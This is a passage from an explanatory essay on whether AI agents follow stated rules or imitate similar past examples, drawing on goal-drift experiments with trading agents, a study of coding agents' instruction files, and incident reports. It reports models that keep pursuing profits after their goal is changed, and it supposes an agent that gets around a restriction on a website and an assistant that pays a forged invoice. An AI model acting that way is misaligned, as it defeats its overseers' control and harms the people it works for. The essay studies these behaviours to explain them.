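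In some cases, it helped to state in the system prompt that the agent must use its entire budget for the goal, including the money in stocks it already held. With this sentence, GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal perfectly, which it had not done without it. Most other models drifted about as much as before or slightly less, and Gemini without reasoning drifted marginally more. The formula helps explain why the wording could matter. An agent that puts 60% of its budget into the right stocks and leaves the rest unspent gets a drift score of 0.2, although it has bought nothing that conflicts with its goal. Here the clearer prompt corrects a misunderstanding about how much to invest, without changing which goal the agent pursues.

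In another test, without the other agent, each model pursued profits for 15 rounds before the researchers changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude with reasoning usually did too. In nearly every run, the model followed one goal or the other completely.

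Either rules or similarity could produce this all-or-nothing pattern. The agent may be choosing between two rules, one stated in the prompt and one inferred from the record. Or it may be following similar examples, since after it has bought profitable stocks for 15 rounds, the next round resembles all of them, and each further purchase adds another example. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to vary how closely the new rounds resembled the old ones, for instance by changing the format of the market reports.

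### Coding agents and their instruction files

Programmers often give a coding agent a file of instructions to read at the start of each session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the layout of these files affects how well agents follow them. The file told Anthropic's Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". A function is a named block of code, so a single session could contain many chances to follow the instruction. Agents that were not given the instruction wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions.

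Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction. None of these had a detectable effect on how often agents followed the instruction. In the cleanest comparison, agents followed it in 63.7% of functions without a contradicting file and 64.1% with one. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect for file length and contradiction, but the study could not rule out small effects for the instruction's position and the number of files.

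Within sessions, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. If an agent starts with a 70% chance of adding the comment, a constant decline at this rate would reduce that chance to 57% after ten more functions. The actual decline was not constant and varied by task. It was steep when agents built an analytics page but absent on average when they added a login system. McMillan found this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it.

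One possible explanation is that agents imitate their own omissions. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first came by the fourth function. Agents still added the comment 55% of the time after that, so one omission did not make them abandon the instruction. In the analytics task, compliance for components, the reusable parts of a page, fell from 98% in the first three functions of a session to 14% in the last stretch, but it stayed high for files that define whole pages and layouts. An exemplar-based agent might behave this way because a new component resembles earlier components more than it resembles a page. But the agent may instead have adopted a narrower rule that small components didn't need the comment.

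Existing code could have a similar influence. Agents complied in 45.1% of functions when they reorganized an existing sidebar, compared with 71.3% when they built the analytics page from scratch. None of the existing functions contained the comment, so each was in effect an example of omitting it. The two tasks also differed in many other ways, and McMillan draws no general conclusion from the gap. To test the influence directly, researchers could pause a session halfway through and edit its earlier functions so that all or none of them had the comment, while keeping the instruction and session length the same.

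### What incident reports leave open

Reports about deployed agents describe more realistic situations than those in any of these experiments. For example, a company might report that its agent ran into a restriction while working on a real website and found a way around it.

This behaviour could come from an abstract rule, such as "finish the task whatever gets in the way". It could also come from similarity, if the agent had got past obstacles in comparable situations in training or earlier in the same session. Or the agent may have misread the restriction. The same log of events could fit all three explanations. Telling them apart would require varying the context, which nobody has done for a real incident.

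Suppose the assistant in the earlier example pays the forged invoice, and the owner looks through the log. She finds her instruction, 16 genuine payments to supplier X, and then the payment to the fraudster. She can't tell from this one payment whether the assistant followed the rule "pay X's invoices" or paid because the invoice looked like the others. Incident reports also tend to record only failures, so they don't show how often the same agent met a similar case and stopped.

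Researchers can still use a log in an experiment by having a model continue it from any step, as Menon and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini's record. The owner could rerun the last step with the same forged invoice, but replace the 16 payments with ones that follow the same policy and look quite different. The assistant should pay the invoice as often as before if it had inferred a rule about paying X, and less often if it had relied on resemblance to the earlier payments.
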